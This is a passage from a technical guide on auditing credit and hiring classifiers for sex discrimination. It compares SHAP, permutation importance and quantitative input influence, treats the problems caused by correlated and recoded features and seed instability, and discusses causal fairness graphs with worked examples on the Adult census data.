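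An auditor can also misread the units of SHAP values. For a yes-or-no classifier built with XGBoost, a boosting library, the tree explainer by default gives values in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), rather than in probability, p. B's marginal value for sex is 0.05 in probability but about 0.27 in log-odds, so someone who read 0.27 as 27 percentage points would overstate the value more than fivefold. The auditor can request probabilities instead, but currently only with marginal filling.

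### Permutation importance

Permutation importance goes back to Leo Breiman's 2001 work on random forests. The auditor measures the model's error, shuffles the sex column among the rows, and measures the error again without retraining. The rise in error is the column's importance. Unlike SHAP, this requires the true outcomes, here whether each person repaid. Breiman used the rows left out of each tree's training data, and for other models the auditor can use training or test data. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives*, sum the rise in error over all rows, whereas the figures below are averages per row.

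Suppose the error is the squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for repaid, 0 for not), and suppose B is calibrated, meaning that in each of the four kinds of people the score equals the actual repayment rate. After the shuffle, half of the rows have the wrong sex, and B's score in those rows is off by 0.1. The squared error therefore rises by ½ × 0.1² = 0.005 on average. Shuffling hours puts half of the scores off by 0.5, and the error rises by ½ × 0.5² = 0.125. In general, the rise is

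importance = 2 × coefficient² × variance of the feature

Both features have a variance of 0.25, which gives the same two figures. Hooker and Mentch prove this formula for linear models fitted by least squares. A calibrated model satisfies it for a similar reason, since its remaining errors are unrelated to its inputs and so cancel out of the comparison.

B's weight on sex is a fifth of its weight on hours. Marginal SHAP keeps that ratio, at 0.05 to 0.25, but permutation importance based on squared error changes it to 1 to 25 because it squares the weights. Shuffling hours raises B's squared error from 0.175 to 0.300, while shuffling sex raises it only to 0.180, so the bar for sex would be easy to miss on a chart with a dozen features. But if the lender approves scores of 0.75 or more, sex decides the outcome for everyone who works long hours, since those with S = 1 score 0.8 and those with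 S = 0 score 0.7. Taking the square roots of the increases in error before comparing features restores the 1-to-5 ratio.

Permutation importance also has no direction. If C is calibrated to its own set of outcomes, sex has an importance of 0.02, but that figure doesn't show which sex C penalizes. Like SHAP, permutation importance depends on the makeup of the file. If 90% of the rows had S = 1, the variance of sex would drop to 0.09 and its importance to about 0.007, even though C would treat everybody the same as before.

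The bigger problem for an audit is that permutation importance measures how much a feature improves accuracy. Suppose repayment depends only on hours, at the rates in A's formula, but the lender uses C. C's squared error is then 0.179, and shuffling the sex column lowers it to 0.175, so the importance of sex is −0.004. It would be exactly 0 if sex and hours were unrelated in the file. In both cases, C still lowers the score of everyone with S = 1 by 0.2. Permutation importance can therefore miss a model that discriminates without gaining any accuracy from it, which is a case auditors particularly want to catch.

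### Quantitative input influence

A year before Lundberg and Lee's paper, Datta, Sen and Zick, in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (2016), proposed a measure that an auditor can point at something other than accuracy. The auditor picks a quantity of interest Q, such as one person's result, the approval rate for women, or the gap between groups. The influence of input i on Q is

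ι(i) = Q(X) − Q(X with input i redrawn at random)

The redrawn values come from the input's overall distribution, independently of the rest of the row. For example, a moving company's classifier takes gender and the ability to lift heavy weights as inputs, and the two are correlated. The classifier approves 20% of women. Replacing every woman's gender with a random value leaves that rate unchanged, while replacing lifting ability increases women's hiring by 20%. The analyst concludes that lifting ability, not gender, drives the women's results, a finding that matters for a business necessity defense.

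Pointing the measure at the size of the group gap is especially useful. In the running example it works out as follows.

| | Size of group gap | Gap with sex redrawn | Gap with hours redrawn | Influence of sex | Influence of hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| C | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

Hours account for all of A's gap and two thirds of B's. In C, the two inputs currently cancel, so redrawing either column would open a gap of 0.2, in opposite directions for the two columns. This is why C's figures are negative. The method is a good way to find which column a disparity comes through, but it doesn't explain why that column differs between the sexes.

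Datta and colleagues tried the measure on the Adult census extract, using four types of classifier that predict high income. They trained each type with gender as an input and again without it. Removing gender reduced its influence on the result from between 0.012 and 0.044 to exactly zero. However, their measure of disparity between the sexes rose for logistic regression and the decision tree, fell for the other two, and never dropped below 0.29. In a separate test with gender included, marital status had more influence on the disparity than gender did.

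Redrawing one input at a time can miss features that matter only together. If a rule approves only people who are both old and well paid, changing only the age or only the income of a young, poor applicant makes no difference. In one classifier trained on Adult, no single input could change the result for more than half of the 19,537 people. Datta and colleagues therefore also redraw sets of inputs and combine the effects with Shapley's formula. Applied to one person's score, this gives the same numbers as marginal SHAP. Their version removes inputs from the full row and measures what each removal takes away, while SHAP starts with no inputs and measures what each one adds. The two agree because Shapley's formula averages over all orders. Janzing and colleagues say that Datta and colleagues' 2016 paper already contained all of their own ideas, at least implicitly.

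### The dispute over marginal and conditional filling

The two ways of filling in unknown values give the same result when features are independent, so the disagreement matters only when features are correlated, as they nearly always are in personal data.

Janzing and colleagues argue for marginal filling by separating a person's real features from the numbers entered into the model. The two normally match, but anyone running the model can enter a different number without changing the person. The inputs cause the output, and the auditor needs no other causal fact. Setting an input by hand breaks its link with the other inputs, which keep their usual joint distribution. The expected output after this intervention is exactly the marginal v(T), whatever the causal relations in the real world.

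Their counterexample to conditional filling has two features that are always equal, each 0 or 1 with probability one half, and a model that returns the first one. For a row with two ones, the output is ½ above average. Marginal SHAP gives all of this to the first feature. Under conditional filling, learning the second feature reveals the first, so each gets ¼, although the model never uses the second. This does not contradict Shapley's condition that a member who never changes v gets nothing, because the second feature changes the conditional v even though it doesn't affect the model's output.

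They also ran simulations in which marginal values came much closer to the right answer than conditional ones. These add little to the argument, because the models were linear and the "right answer" was the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, which is what marginal SHAP computes for a linear model. Someone who preferred conditional values would not accept that as the right answer.

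Rozenfeld argues that conditional filling treats correlation as causation and that auditors should avoid it when features are correlated. With two features, the conditional value is the average of the values under two causal assumptions, one that the first feature affects the second and one that the second affects the first. For A, sex would get 0.12 if sex affected hours and 0 if hours affected sex, so it gets 0.06. Conditional SHAP gives both assumptions equal weight, even though working long hours doesn't determine a person's sex.

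Defenders of conditional filling worry that marginal filling combines values without regard to whether they occur together, so the model may have to score people unlike any it was trained on. *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification* (Sliwinski, Strobel and Zick, 2017) gives the example of a medical classifier that has to assess pregnant men. *The Kernel SHAP Method*, a guide to an R package that computes conditional values, warns that Kernel SHAP may be completely wrong when features are highly dependent. The running example avoids this problem because all four combinations are common and the formulas hold everywhere, but real classifiers often have it.

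Heskes and colleagues criticize marginal values for a different reason, which is that they can represent only direct effects. Suppose the season affects the temperature, and the temperature affects a model's prediction of bike rentals. Marginal SHAP gives the same explanation for a 13-degree day in winter and a 13-degree day in fall, even though 13 degrees is warm for winter and cool for fall. The season gets no credit, although it is the root cause. A has the same structure in the effect graph. Sex raises the average score by 0.24 through hours, but marginal SHAP still gives sex 0.

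This reply does not justify conditional filling, which Heskes and colleagues also fault because it spreads credit the same way whether one feature affects the other or both have a common cause. For example, A gets 0.06 in both graphs. Heskes and colleagues propose causal Shapley values, which replace both kinds of filling with a calculation from a causal graph.

Chen and colleagues, who include Lundberg and Lee, think the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP values depends on the application. In their first experiment, a logistic regression predicted defaults on LendingClub loans. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, then set them to their averages one at a time in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result is nearly guaranteed because the test measures how the model's output changes with its inputs, but that is also what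 a rejected applicant wants to know. In the second experiment, they simulated patients' responses to a drug as the summed activity of 40 genes out of 1,000, plus noise. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 because it also gave credit to correlated genes that the model had dropped as redundant.

Chen and colleagues also suggest that conditional values could help detect bias. They trained a model of five-year mortality on health survey data from 25,535 people, leaving out body mass index. Body mass index still got credit because it correlates with waist size and other inputs. Conditional SHAP can likewise give credit to a sensitive attribute that the developer removed. But they acknowledge that an auditor has easier ways to find this out. A's 0.06 is a quarter of the group gap of 0.24, which the auditor can compute with one subtraction.

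Researchers have not settled whether to use conditional or marginal Shapley values. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls conditional values standard and leaves out marginal ones, but most settings in the most popular software compute marginal values. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method relies on assumptions and that researchers should report theirs.

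For an audit of input influence, Janzing and colleagues have the better argument. The auditor wants to know whether this classifier responds to the sex entry, and conditional values can't establish that because they can be positive even for a classifier with no sex input. They also require an estimate of how every set of features depends on every other. Counting rows is enough in the running example, but dozens of columns would require separate modeling, which introduces its own errors. Heskes and colleagues' objection is correct, but it is a reason to compute attribute influence separately.

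### What a zero or a non-zero score for sex supports

Marginal SHAP values of zero for everyone in the file are good evidence that the classifier does not respond to the sex entry. A zero for one person is weaker evidence, because opposite effects can cancel. For example, a classifier on the same file might add 0.13 for S = 1 among people with short hours and subtract 0.07 for S = 1 among people with long hours. For a person with S = 1 and long hours, the two effects cancel in Shapley's average and sex gets exactly 0, although changing the entry to S = 0 would raise that person's score by 0.07. The safest and simplest check is to change the sex entry in every row and compare the scores.

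A non-zero marginal value too large to be sampling error shows that the classifier uses sex, which is the kind of evidence sought in a disparate treatment inquiry. The value does not show that any decision depends on sex, because with a threshold of 0.5, C approves the same people whatever their sex entry is. It also does not show that the group with negative values has lower scores overall. The two groups have the same average score under C, even though the value for sex is −0.10 for everyone with S = 1.

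Conditional SHAP supports much weaker conclusions about whether the classifier uses sex. A non-zero value for sex can come from the classifier's use of sex or from a correlated feature, and the value alone doesn't show which. A value of zero doesn't rule out the use of sex either. If C's weight on sex were −0.125 instead of −0.2, the conditional value for a person with S = 1 and long hours would be exactly 0, because the positive contribution from the correlation between sex and hours would cancel the negative contribution from the weight on sex.

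A clearly non-zero permutation importance shows that the model responds to the sex column, but not which sex it favors. A zero shows only that the model's accuracy does not depend on that column. Because shuffling is random, the auditor should repeat it many times before treating a figure as small as B's 0.005 as zero or non-zero.

An auditor who finds a marginal value of zero for sex in classifier A can report that A ignores the recorded sex, but not that sex has no influence on A's scores.

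## How the standard scores fail when features are correlated

Unlike the running example, real datasets often have columns that almost determine one another. SHAP and permutation importance can then mislead even an auditor who only wants to know how much each input influences the classifier's output.

### Impossible rows

The Adult census extract records each person's sex and their role in the household, such as "husband" or "wife". When an auditor shuffles the sex column, or uses SHAP to fill it in from its marginal distribution, some rows combine "female" with "husband". The classifier saw almost no such rows in training, so its scores for them depend on how that kind of model extrapolates.

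Suppose half of the people in a small file are women, a quarter are husbands, and a quarter are men who are not husbands. A classifier gives husbands 0.6 and everyone else 0.4. Let q be the score it would give a female husband. The average score is 0.45, and it stays at 0.45 if the auditor enters "male" in every row. Entering "husband" in every row makes half of the rows female husbands, so the average becomes (0.6 + q)/2. A husband's marginal SHAP value for sex is therefore

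½ × (0.45 − 0.45) + ½ × [0.6 − (0.6 + q)/2] = 0.15 − 0.25q

| Score for a female husband (q) | SHAP value of sex for a husband | Change in his score if the auditor overwrites his sex |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.05 | −0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | −0.10 | +0.4 |

The three classifiers in this table give every real person the same score, yet the SHAP value for sex is positive, zero or negative depending on the classifier. Overwriting the sex entry, otherwise the simplest check on a SHAP value, has the same weakness. Here the auditor can instead change both columns at once and compare a husband with a wife, whose score is 0.4 under all three classifiers. Both are people who could exist, but the comparison assumes that a wife is the right counterpart to a husband.

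Impossible rows are common. *Variable importance without impossible data* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2022) mentions patients whose systolic blood pressure is below their diastolic pressure.

Hooker and Mentch explain why extrapolation tends to exaggerate the importance of correlated features. They simulated an outcome that depends on ten features with known coefficients, and gave two of the features a correlation of 0.9. Random forests and neural networks ranked those two above three others with the same coefficient, and often above one with a larger coefficient. Linear models still ranked the features correctly, and every model did when all the features were independent, so the error requires both correlated features and a flexible model.

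In a second simulation, the outcome depends on x₁ alone, but x₂ has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁, so the data lie along a diagonal and two corners of the feature space are empty. Shuffling x₂ moves many points into those corners, where each tree in the forest predicts the average outcome of training points from one end of the diagonal or the other, depending on where the tree split. The predictions change a lot as a result, so x₂ looks important although it has no effect on the outcome. Neural networks err differently, because their predictions in the empty corners vary widely from one network to the next. Larger samples removed the exaggeration when the correlation was weak but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

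Marginal SHAP has a similar problem. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, tested it on a model trained to detect outliers among 10,000 points with 20 features. The outliers differed from normal points only in that their first five features broke the usual correlations. The model found every outlier, so a correct explanation would give those five features the largest values. Marginal SHAP did not for a quarter of the outliers when the data had very little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional SHAP made far fewer errors. This is a stronger argument for conditional filling than those in the earlier dispute, although the test favors it because the outliers are defined by broken correlations.

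Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. They fitted a linear regression with interaction terms to Boston house prices. One house was worth $8,800 and the model predicted $6,000, but the SHAP value for its property tax rate was $448,000, because SHAP had averaged over predictions as low as −$1 million. This regression was also the most accurate of their three models on test data, so good accuracy does not prevent the problem. Their random forest was affected much less, partly because a forest averages prices from its training data and so cannot predict outside their range.

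### Remedies that change the question

Each way of avoiding impossible rows also changes what the score measures.

Conditional permutation redraws a feature from its distribution given the person's other features. One version, conditional model reliance, predicts the feature from the other columns, shuffles only the prediction errors, and adds them back. Borgonovo and colleagues found that this can still produce values outside the feature's real range, so they first use ranks to convert each column to a normal distribution, then convert it back after the shuffle. They also apply the conversion to knockoffs, which are random stand-ins that preserve the correlations among the real columns. They prove that both methods generate realistic rows if the converted columns are jointly normal. That assumption suits income or age better than a column with two values, such as sex.

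The two remedies can disagree widely. In the Boston regression, the importance of large-lot zoning fell from about 220 to 0.72 with the first method and to 54 with knockoffs.

Both measure what a feature contributes beyond the other columns. For a linear model, Hooker and Mentch show that conditional permutation replaces the feature's variance in the importance formula with the variance that remains once the other features are known. In classifier B, knowing a person's hours reduces the variance of sex from 0.25 to 0.21, so the importance of sex falls from 0.005 to 0.0042. The drop is much larger under strong correlation. In the ten-feature simulation, Borgonovo and colleagues calculate a true conditional importance of 0.033 for the two correlated features, compared with 0.167 when they are independent, although their coefficients are the same.

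Conditional permutation has a serious drawback in an audit for disparate treatment. Suppose a lender's file has a sex column and a title column (Mr. or Ms.), and the classifier subtracts 0.2 from the score when the sex entry is female. Conditional permutation shuffles sex only among applicants with the same title, who all have the same sex, so it leaves the column unchanged and gives it an importance of zero.

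Another remedy is to delete or shuffle the column and train a new model. This avoids scoring unfamiliar rows, but it measures how much accuracy the lender would lose without the column. That measurement is useful in a search for less discriminatory alternatives, but it is little evidence about the deployed classifier. In the example with titles, the loss would again be zero because the new model could infer sex from the title.

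The third proposal from Borgonovo and colleagues limits how far a feature's value can change. Like accumulated local effects plots, it divides the feature's range into narrow intervals and moves each person's value only from one end of its interval to the other. One of the two resulting indices gave the correlated features in the ten-feature simulation the same importance as others with equal coefficients. This index is therefore the closest of these remedies to input influence, though its values depend on the width of the intervals. The method works for age but not for sex, which can't be changed in small steps.

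### Near-duplicate features

Even without impossible rows, a model can divide its reliance between two similar columns in many ways. Suppose the running example's file has a second hours column, T, taken from payroll records, that matches H in every row. The formulas 0.2 + 0.6H, 0.2 + 0.6T and 0.2 + 0.3H + 0.3T all give everyone the same score as A. For a person with long hours, marginal SHAP gives H a value of 0.30 under the first formula, 0 under the second and 0.15 under the third.

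Retraining with a different random seed can change which of two correlated features a gradient-boosted model relies on more. Gradient boosting builds its trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before. According to *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), whichever correlated feature is used first gains a lasting advantage, because the remaining errors make it more likely to be chosen again.

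Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, formalize this as a theorem with a computer-checked proof. They want a feature ranking to be faithful (following the order of importances in each model), stable (the same for every training run) and complete (ordering every pair of features). If two runs order a pair differently, no ranking can be all three. A stable and complete ranking must put the same feature of that pair higher for both runs, which makes it unfaithful to one of them.

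Their version for fairness audits compares a proxy j, such as zip code, with an ordinary feature k, such as income bracket. It has two conditions:

- The correlation between the features exceeds some threshold.
- Their average importances over many training runs are close, with |μⱼ − μₖ| < zσ/√M. Here σ is the standard deviation, across runs, of the difference in importance, M is the number of models the auditor examines, and z is the usual cutoff for statistical significance.

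The theorem implies that an audit of one model flags the proxy with probability ½, plus or minus a small error. Two audits of separately trained models would therefore disagree about half the time.

The second condition is too loose to guarantee a coin flip. With M = 1 and z = 1.96, it allows a gap of almost two standard deviations. The same work gives a formula for the flip rate, the share of training runs that put a pair in its less common order, and at a gap of one standard deviation that rate is 16%. The proof treats the two features as interchangeable, so a coin flip requires a gap close to zero. Even at small gaps, the measured rates were usually lower than the formula predicted. Among 674 correlated pairs with gaps below half a standard deviation, the average flip rate was 18%, compared with a predicted 40%. "Flagging" here also means ranking the proxy above the other feature, which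 is a different test from asking whether the proxy has any sizable influence.

Still, the instability is common. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted models on each of 77 public datasets, and in 52 of them at least one correlated pair had a flip rate above 10%. In a simulation of loan decisions with five correlated kinds of income, the main reason for rejection depended on which of 25 models the lender used for 43% of the 6,602 rejected applicants. But correlation alone does not cause the instability. In 32,581 Lending Club loans, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their ranking never changed because age mattered about three times as much as length of credit history.

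### One deployed model or a way of training models

Caraker and colleagues write that the audit's conclusion depends on the seed and not on the model's actual reliance on the protected attribute, but that reliance can itself change with the seed. If one seed produces a model that uses zip code and another produces a model that uses income, SHAP can be right about both. The two models may also treat some people differently, such as a high earner in a poor neighborhood. If the first model rejects an applicant, what the second would have decided doesn't matter to that applicant.

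The theorem therefore limits claims about a training procedure more than claims about a deployed model, as Caraker and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper. An auditor can report that this version of the classifier relies on zip code, but cannot conclude from one version that the lender's method favors zip code or that next quarter's model will. Their proposed solution, averaging SHAP values over about 25 retrained models, suits claims about the method. It could hide a problem in the deployed model, which may rely heavily on a proxy even if most of the 25 do not.

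SHAP values can vary even for a fixed model, because SHAP software usually uses a random sample of background rows. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) separately varied the training seed and the sample of 100 background rows. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on small datasets, such as German Credit with 988 rows, while changing the background sample caused more on two datasets of about 45,000 rows. For one neural network trained on the larger credit file, two SHAP runs on the same applicant gave different top features 43% of the time. The values changed very little, but several were so close that tiny changes reordered the features. An auditor should therefore report the values with their spread instead of a ranking.

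Caraker and colleagues found that retraining mattered far more than the explainer, but they ran that comparison on a breast cancer dataset with 569 rows, so the two results are compatible.

### Changing how a column is coded

SHAP values also depend on how the developer represents a feature. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, using 2018 census survey data from Virginia. They used XGBoost to predict income above $50,000 (46,144 people) and public health insurance coverage (25,524 people), and changed the features by grouping age into bins and merging racial categories.

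In the income data, binning age moved it by as many as 20 places in some people's feature-importance rankings. When age had been the most important feature, it often fell by three to five places. Coarser bins generally gave age less importance, and the effect varied across age groups. Merging White and Black people, or White and Asian people, into one category could reduce the importance of race to nearly zero.

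In the main experiments, the researchers retrained the classifier for each coding, so part of the change in scores reflects a real change in the classifier. A classifier trained on only five age bands has less information about age, and one trained with White and Black applicants merged into a single category cannot distinguish them through that column. It may still distinguish them through proxies, whatever the merged column's score. A model's owner can also deliberately make these scores look harmless, so the auditor should compute them independently, using the original data.

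Splitting one feature into several columns causes a different error. Many developers use one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own yes-or-no column. Suppose C's developer replaces the sex column with two columns, "S is 1" and "S is 0", and the model subtracts 0.1 for the first and adds 0.1 for the second. Once the constant is adjusted, everyone gets the same score as before. But each column now has a SHAP value of −0.05 for a person with S = 1, half of the original −0.10. Permutation importance falls further, from 0.02 to 0.005 per column, so the sum of the two is half the original. Shuffling one column without the other also creates rows marked as both sexes or neither.

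### Checks an auditor can run

The first check is a table of correlations between all columns, with counts for each combination of sex and the other categories. The counts are needed because some combinations can be impossible even when correlations are moderate. In the example with husbands, the correlation between the two columns is only 0.58, yet one of the four combinations never occurs. The auditor can then repeat the flip test using only rows whose altered versions resemble real people, and report what share of the file those rows make up. Borgonovo and colleagues also compare the distribution of predictions before and after shuffling. For a classifier, the auditor should compare log-odds, because probabilities stay between 0 and 1 however badly the model extrapolates.

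If the developer provides the training data and code, the auditor can retrain the model with several seeds. Caraker and colleagues suggest five models for each pair of features with a correlation above 0.5. The auditor divides the average difference in importance by its standard error, and treats the pair as unstable if the result is below 1.96. Unstable pairs need at least 25 models. On German Credit, averaging over 25 models eliminated a 40% flip rate between job type and owning a telephone. For the least stable pair in the breast cancer data, the rate was still 30%. If the training procedure has no randomness, the auditor should train on different subsets of the rows instead of changing the seed. For a pretrained tabular model, the auditor can vary the labelled rows it receives. The audit should still report the deployed model's own scores in a separate column, using several background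 samples for each SHAP value.

To check the coding, the auditor should ask for age in years and race in its original categories, then repeat the analysis with a few reasonable alternative codings. A finding that appears under only one set of age bins is a result of how the bins were chosen.

Finally, the auditor can score related columns as a group, by shuffling them together or by treating them as a single feature in the Shapley formula. Shuffling C's two sex columns together restores the importance of 0.02, and the two hours columns together get 0.30 however the model divides its reliance between them. Adding up the columns' separate SHAP values can give a different result from scoring them as a group. *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations* (2021) compared the two approaches on the Adult data with a random forest, and the ranking of the original features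 differed in 10% of cases. Grouping is less informative when the columns have different legal standing. A combined score for zip code and income is stable, but it doesn't show whether the lender relies on the proxy or on the applicant's ability to pay. The auditor can only find that out from applicants whose income is not what their zip code would predict, and there may be few of them when the two columns are highly correlated.

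## Drawing the causal graph and defending it

To measure the influence of a sensitive attribute such as sex, the auditor has to decide which features would have changed if a person's sex had been different. The causal graph records those decisions, and most of the support for them has to come from outside the dataset.

### From a list of columns to a graph

The auditor starts by listing every input of the classifier. The list also includes the sensitive attribute, even if the model doesn't use it, and anything outside the file that might link the attribute to the inputs, such as the recruitment channel in the running example.

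The arrows into the score are the easy part of the graph to defend. The model calculates the score from its inputs, so only those inputs can have arrows into it, and the auditor can check each arrow by changing that input and rerunning the model. Someone studying a real outcome, such as income or repayment, can't check the arrows into it this way.

For each remaining column, the auditor asks whether a person's value would have been different if their sex had been different. The column is a mediator if it would, and a confounder if it wouldn't but is still associated with sex in the file. Timing often helps, because a later event cannot affect an earlier one. A person's sex comes before nearly everything else in a lender's file, so few columns are plausible confounders, usually age, race and country of birth. Sex affects none of these, yet Plečko and Bareinboim found that it is associated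 with both age and race in the Adult census extract, and the file's other columns don't account for the association.

Other attributes are harder to handle. In *Practical Guide for Causal Pathways and Sub-group Disparity Analysis*, Kohankhaki, Raza and colleagues (2024) analyzed race in the Adult dataset. They treated age, sex and marital status as confounders, and education, type of employer, occupation, capital gains and losses, and hours as mediators. The share of people earning more than $50,000 differed by 0.104 between White and non-White people, and they found that 0.057 of this gap was spurious. Their method requires that race affect none of the confounders, so the 0.057 figure depends partly on race not influencing whether people marry.

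The last step is to write down the reason for including or omitting each arrow. For the running example, the list could look like this.

| Claim | Grounds | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Hours affect the score | Changing the hours entry changes the score | A rerun in which it does not |
| Sex affects B's and C's scores directly, but not A's | Changing the sex entry | A rerun with a different result |
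| Sex affects hours | Employers' records show that they offer long shifts mostly to one sex | Records of equal offers |
| Nothing unrecorded affects both sex and hours in the file | The lender recruits through a single channel | A second channel with a different mix of people |

The first two are factual claims about a program. Critics of the audit will concentrate on the other two, which are about employers and recruiters.

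### The standard fairness model

Drawing every arrow is rarely practical. Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ possible graphs, according to *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2026). The analyst has much less to specify under the standard fairness model of Plečko and Bareinboim. If two of the ten variables are the attribute and the outcome, the analyst only has to assign each of the other eight to one of two groups, which can be done in 256 ways.

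The model has these arrows:

- from the attribute to the mediators and to the outcome
- from the confounders to the mediators and to the outcome
- from the mediators to the outcome
- a dashed two-headed arrow between the attribute and the confounders, for a link that the analyst does not have to explain

Plečko and Bareinboim prove that the arrows inside each group do not change the average total, direct and indirect effects or the spurious part. Analysts need to agree on an order within a group only if they want to divide an effect among its members, for example to split the indirect effect between education and occupation.

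The arrows missing from the graph represent its assumptions. Neither the attribute nor any mediator may affect a confounder. There must also be no hidden confounding between the groups, except where the dashed arrow allows it. No unrecorded variable may affect both the attribute and a mediator, both a confounder and a mediator, or both the outcome and the attribute, a confounder or a mediator.

The recruitment graph breaks this rule when the file does not record the channel, because the channel affects both sex and hours. An auditor who still treats hours as a mediator will conclude that sex raises A's average score by 0.24, when the true effect is 0.

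In a classifier audit, hidden confounding of the outcome is impossible if the graph includes all of the model's inputs, because anything unrecorded can affect the score only by changing an input. The auditor still has to defend the assumption that there is no hidden confounding between sex and the mediators, or between the confounders and the mediators.

### Two analyses of the Adult data

In *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues applied the standard fairness model twice to a revised version of the Adult dataset. Both times, the sensitive attribute was gender and the outcome was whether a person's recorded income was at most $50,000. Positive figures mean women are worse off.

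In the first analysis, education was the confounder and weekly hours were the mediator. Women were about 19 percentage points more likely to have a low income, and about 16 of those points were a direct effect of gender. In the second analysis, the confounders were native country and "relationship" (the person's role in the household), and the mediators were hours and occupation. The gap was 0.1736, but the total effect of gender was 0.0053. The other 97% of the gap was spurious, and nearly all of it came from relationship.

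| Confounders | Mediators | Gap | Direct effect | Rest of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Hours | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.03, indirect and spurious together |
| Relationship, native country | Hours, occupation | 0.174 | −0.005 | 0.010 indirect, 0.168 spurious |

A reader of the first analysis would conclude that gender itself greatly disadvantages women. Berarducci and colleagues conclude from the second analysis that there is no substantial discrimination, though they call their explanation of the gap speculative.

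The verdict flips because household role (the relationship variable) is closely tied to both sex and income, and the two graphs treat it differently. A direct effect is whatever does not pass through a listed mediator. The first graph leaves household role out, so its part of the gap counts as direct. The second graph makes it a confounder, so its part counts as spurious. A third graph could make it a mediator, and much of the same gap would then count as indirect, even though the income data are the same in all three analyses.

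Relationship is a doubtful confounder because its values include "husband" and "wife", so it partly encodes sex. A husband would have been a wife had he been a woman, but the model does not allow the sensitive attribute to affect a confounder. Berarducci and colleagues list relationship as a mediator in another example, where the attribute is race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann might argue instead that being a husband is part of what being a man is, in which case no arrow between the two is right.

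The data also pose a problem. To adjust for a confounder, an analyst compares men and women who have the same value of it, then averages those comparisons, weighting each by how common that value is. About 40% of the people in Adult are husbands, so about 40% of the weight falls on a comparison that includes almost no women.

In the small file from the discussion of impossible rows, a quarter of the people are husbands scoring 0.6 and everyone else scores 0.4. Men average 0.5 and women 0.4, a gap of 0.1. The effect of sex on the score depends on the causal graph. If household role is a mediator and there are no confounders, the whole gap is an effect of sex. If household role is a confounder, the effect is 0.25 × (0.6 − q), where q is the score of a female husband.

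| Assumed score of a female husband (q) | Total effect of being male | Spurious part |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.075 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | −0.10 | 0.20 |

The file contains no information about q, so the software must supply a value. Berarducci and colleagues use Laplace smoothing, which adds one imaginary person to every cell of the table for each possible outcome. A cell with no real people then gets a 50% chance of low income. Smoothing is probably also why their gap fell from about 19 points to 17, even though a group gap should not depend on the graph. Their second analysis divides fewer than 50,000 people among roughly 34,000 combinations of sex, relationship, country, occupation and hours, so a great many cells must be empty or nearly empty.

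Recoding "husband" and "wife" as "spouse" solves the problem of missing cases, since both sexes can be spouses, but it doesn't determine whether being a spouse is a confounder or a mediator.

Neither analysis involves a classifier. The 16 points describe incomes in the United States in the 1990s, and they include the effects of everything the graph leaves out, such as occupation. If a classifier were trained on the same data without the sex column, sex would have no direct effect on its predictions.

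Mahajan's *CausalFairnessInAction* did analyze a model's predictions, using a logistic regression trained on Adult. The analysis treated country as the confounder and years of education and occupation as mediators. Women were 20.3 points less likely to get a high-income prediction, of which 16.5 points were direct, 3.9 were indirect and none were spurious. The direct effect is close to the one in the first analysis above, even though education was a confounder there and is a mediator here. But this model had no column for household role, so gender may have been a proxy for marriage. Mahajan notes that analysts lack methods for proving a graph wrong when several compete, which leads to disagreements about conclusions.

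### Selection into the file

Husbands outnumber wives in Adult by about eight to one, although the American population of 1994 had about as many wives as husbands. The imbalance must come from how people were selected into the dataset, so Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic's point about the people missing from Adult applies here. Being married is therefore linked to being male in Adult for reasons that have little to do with any effect of sex on marriage, which partly favors treating relationship as a confounder.

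Selection alone could produce the entire running example. Suppose sex and long hours are unrelated among the people a lender could serve, with a quarter of them in each of the four combinations of sex and hours. The lender's advertising brings in 70% of the people with S = 1 and long hours and 70% of those with S = 0 and short hours, but only 30% of everyone else. The four shares in the file are then 35%, 15%, 15% and 35%, as in the original table. A's gap is 0.24, even though sex has no effect on anyone's score.

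In this case the auditor gets the right answer by treating hours as a confounder, because the dashed arrow allows for an unexplained link. The problem is harder when sex affects hours and selection also depends on both. The auditor then counts the link created by selection as an effect of sex if they treat hours as a mediator, and discards the real effect if they treat hours as a confounder. To separate the real effect from the link created by selection, the auditor needs data from outside the file, such as a survey of working hours among everyone who could have applied.

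### What discovery algorithms can settle

Causal discovery algorithms try to infer the arrows from the data. PC, one of the oldest, starts with a line between every pair of variables and removes a line when the two variables are unrelated once some of the others are known. If two variables are unrelated on their own but become related once a third is known, PC infers that both have arrows into the third. FCI works similarly but allows for hidden common causes, so it leaves more of the graph undecided. GES searches for the graph that best trades off fit against complexity.

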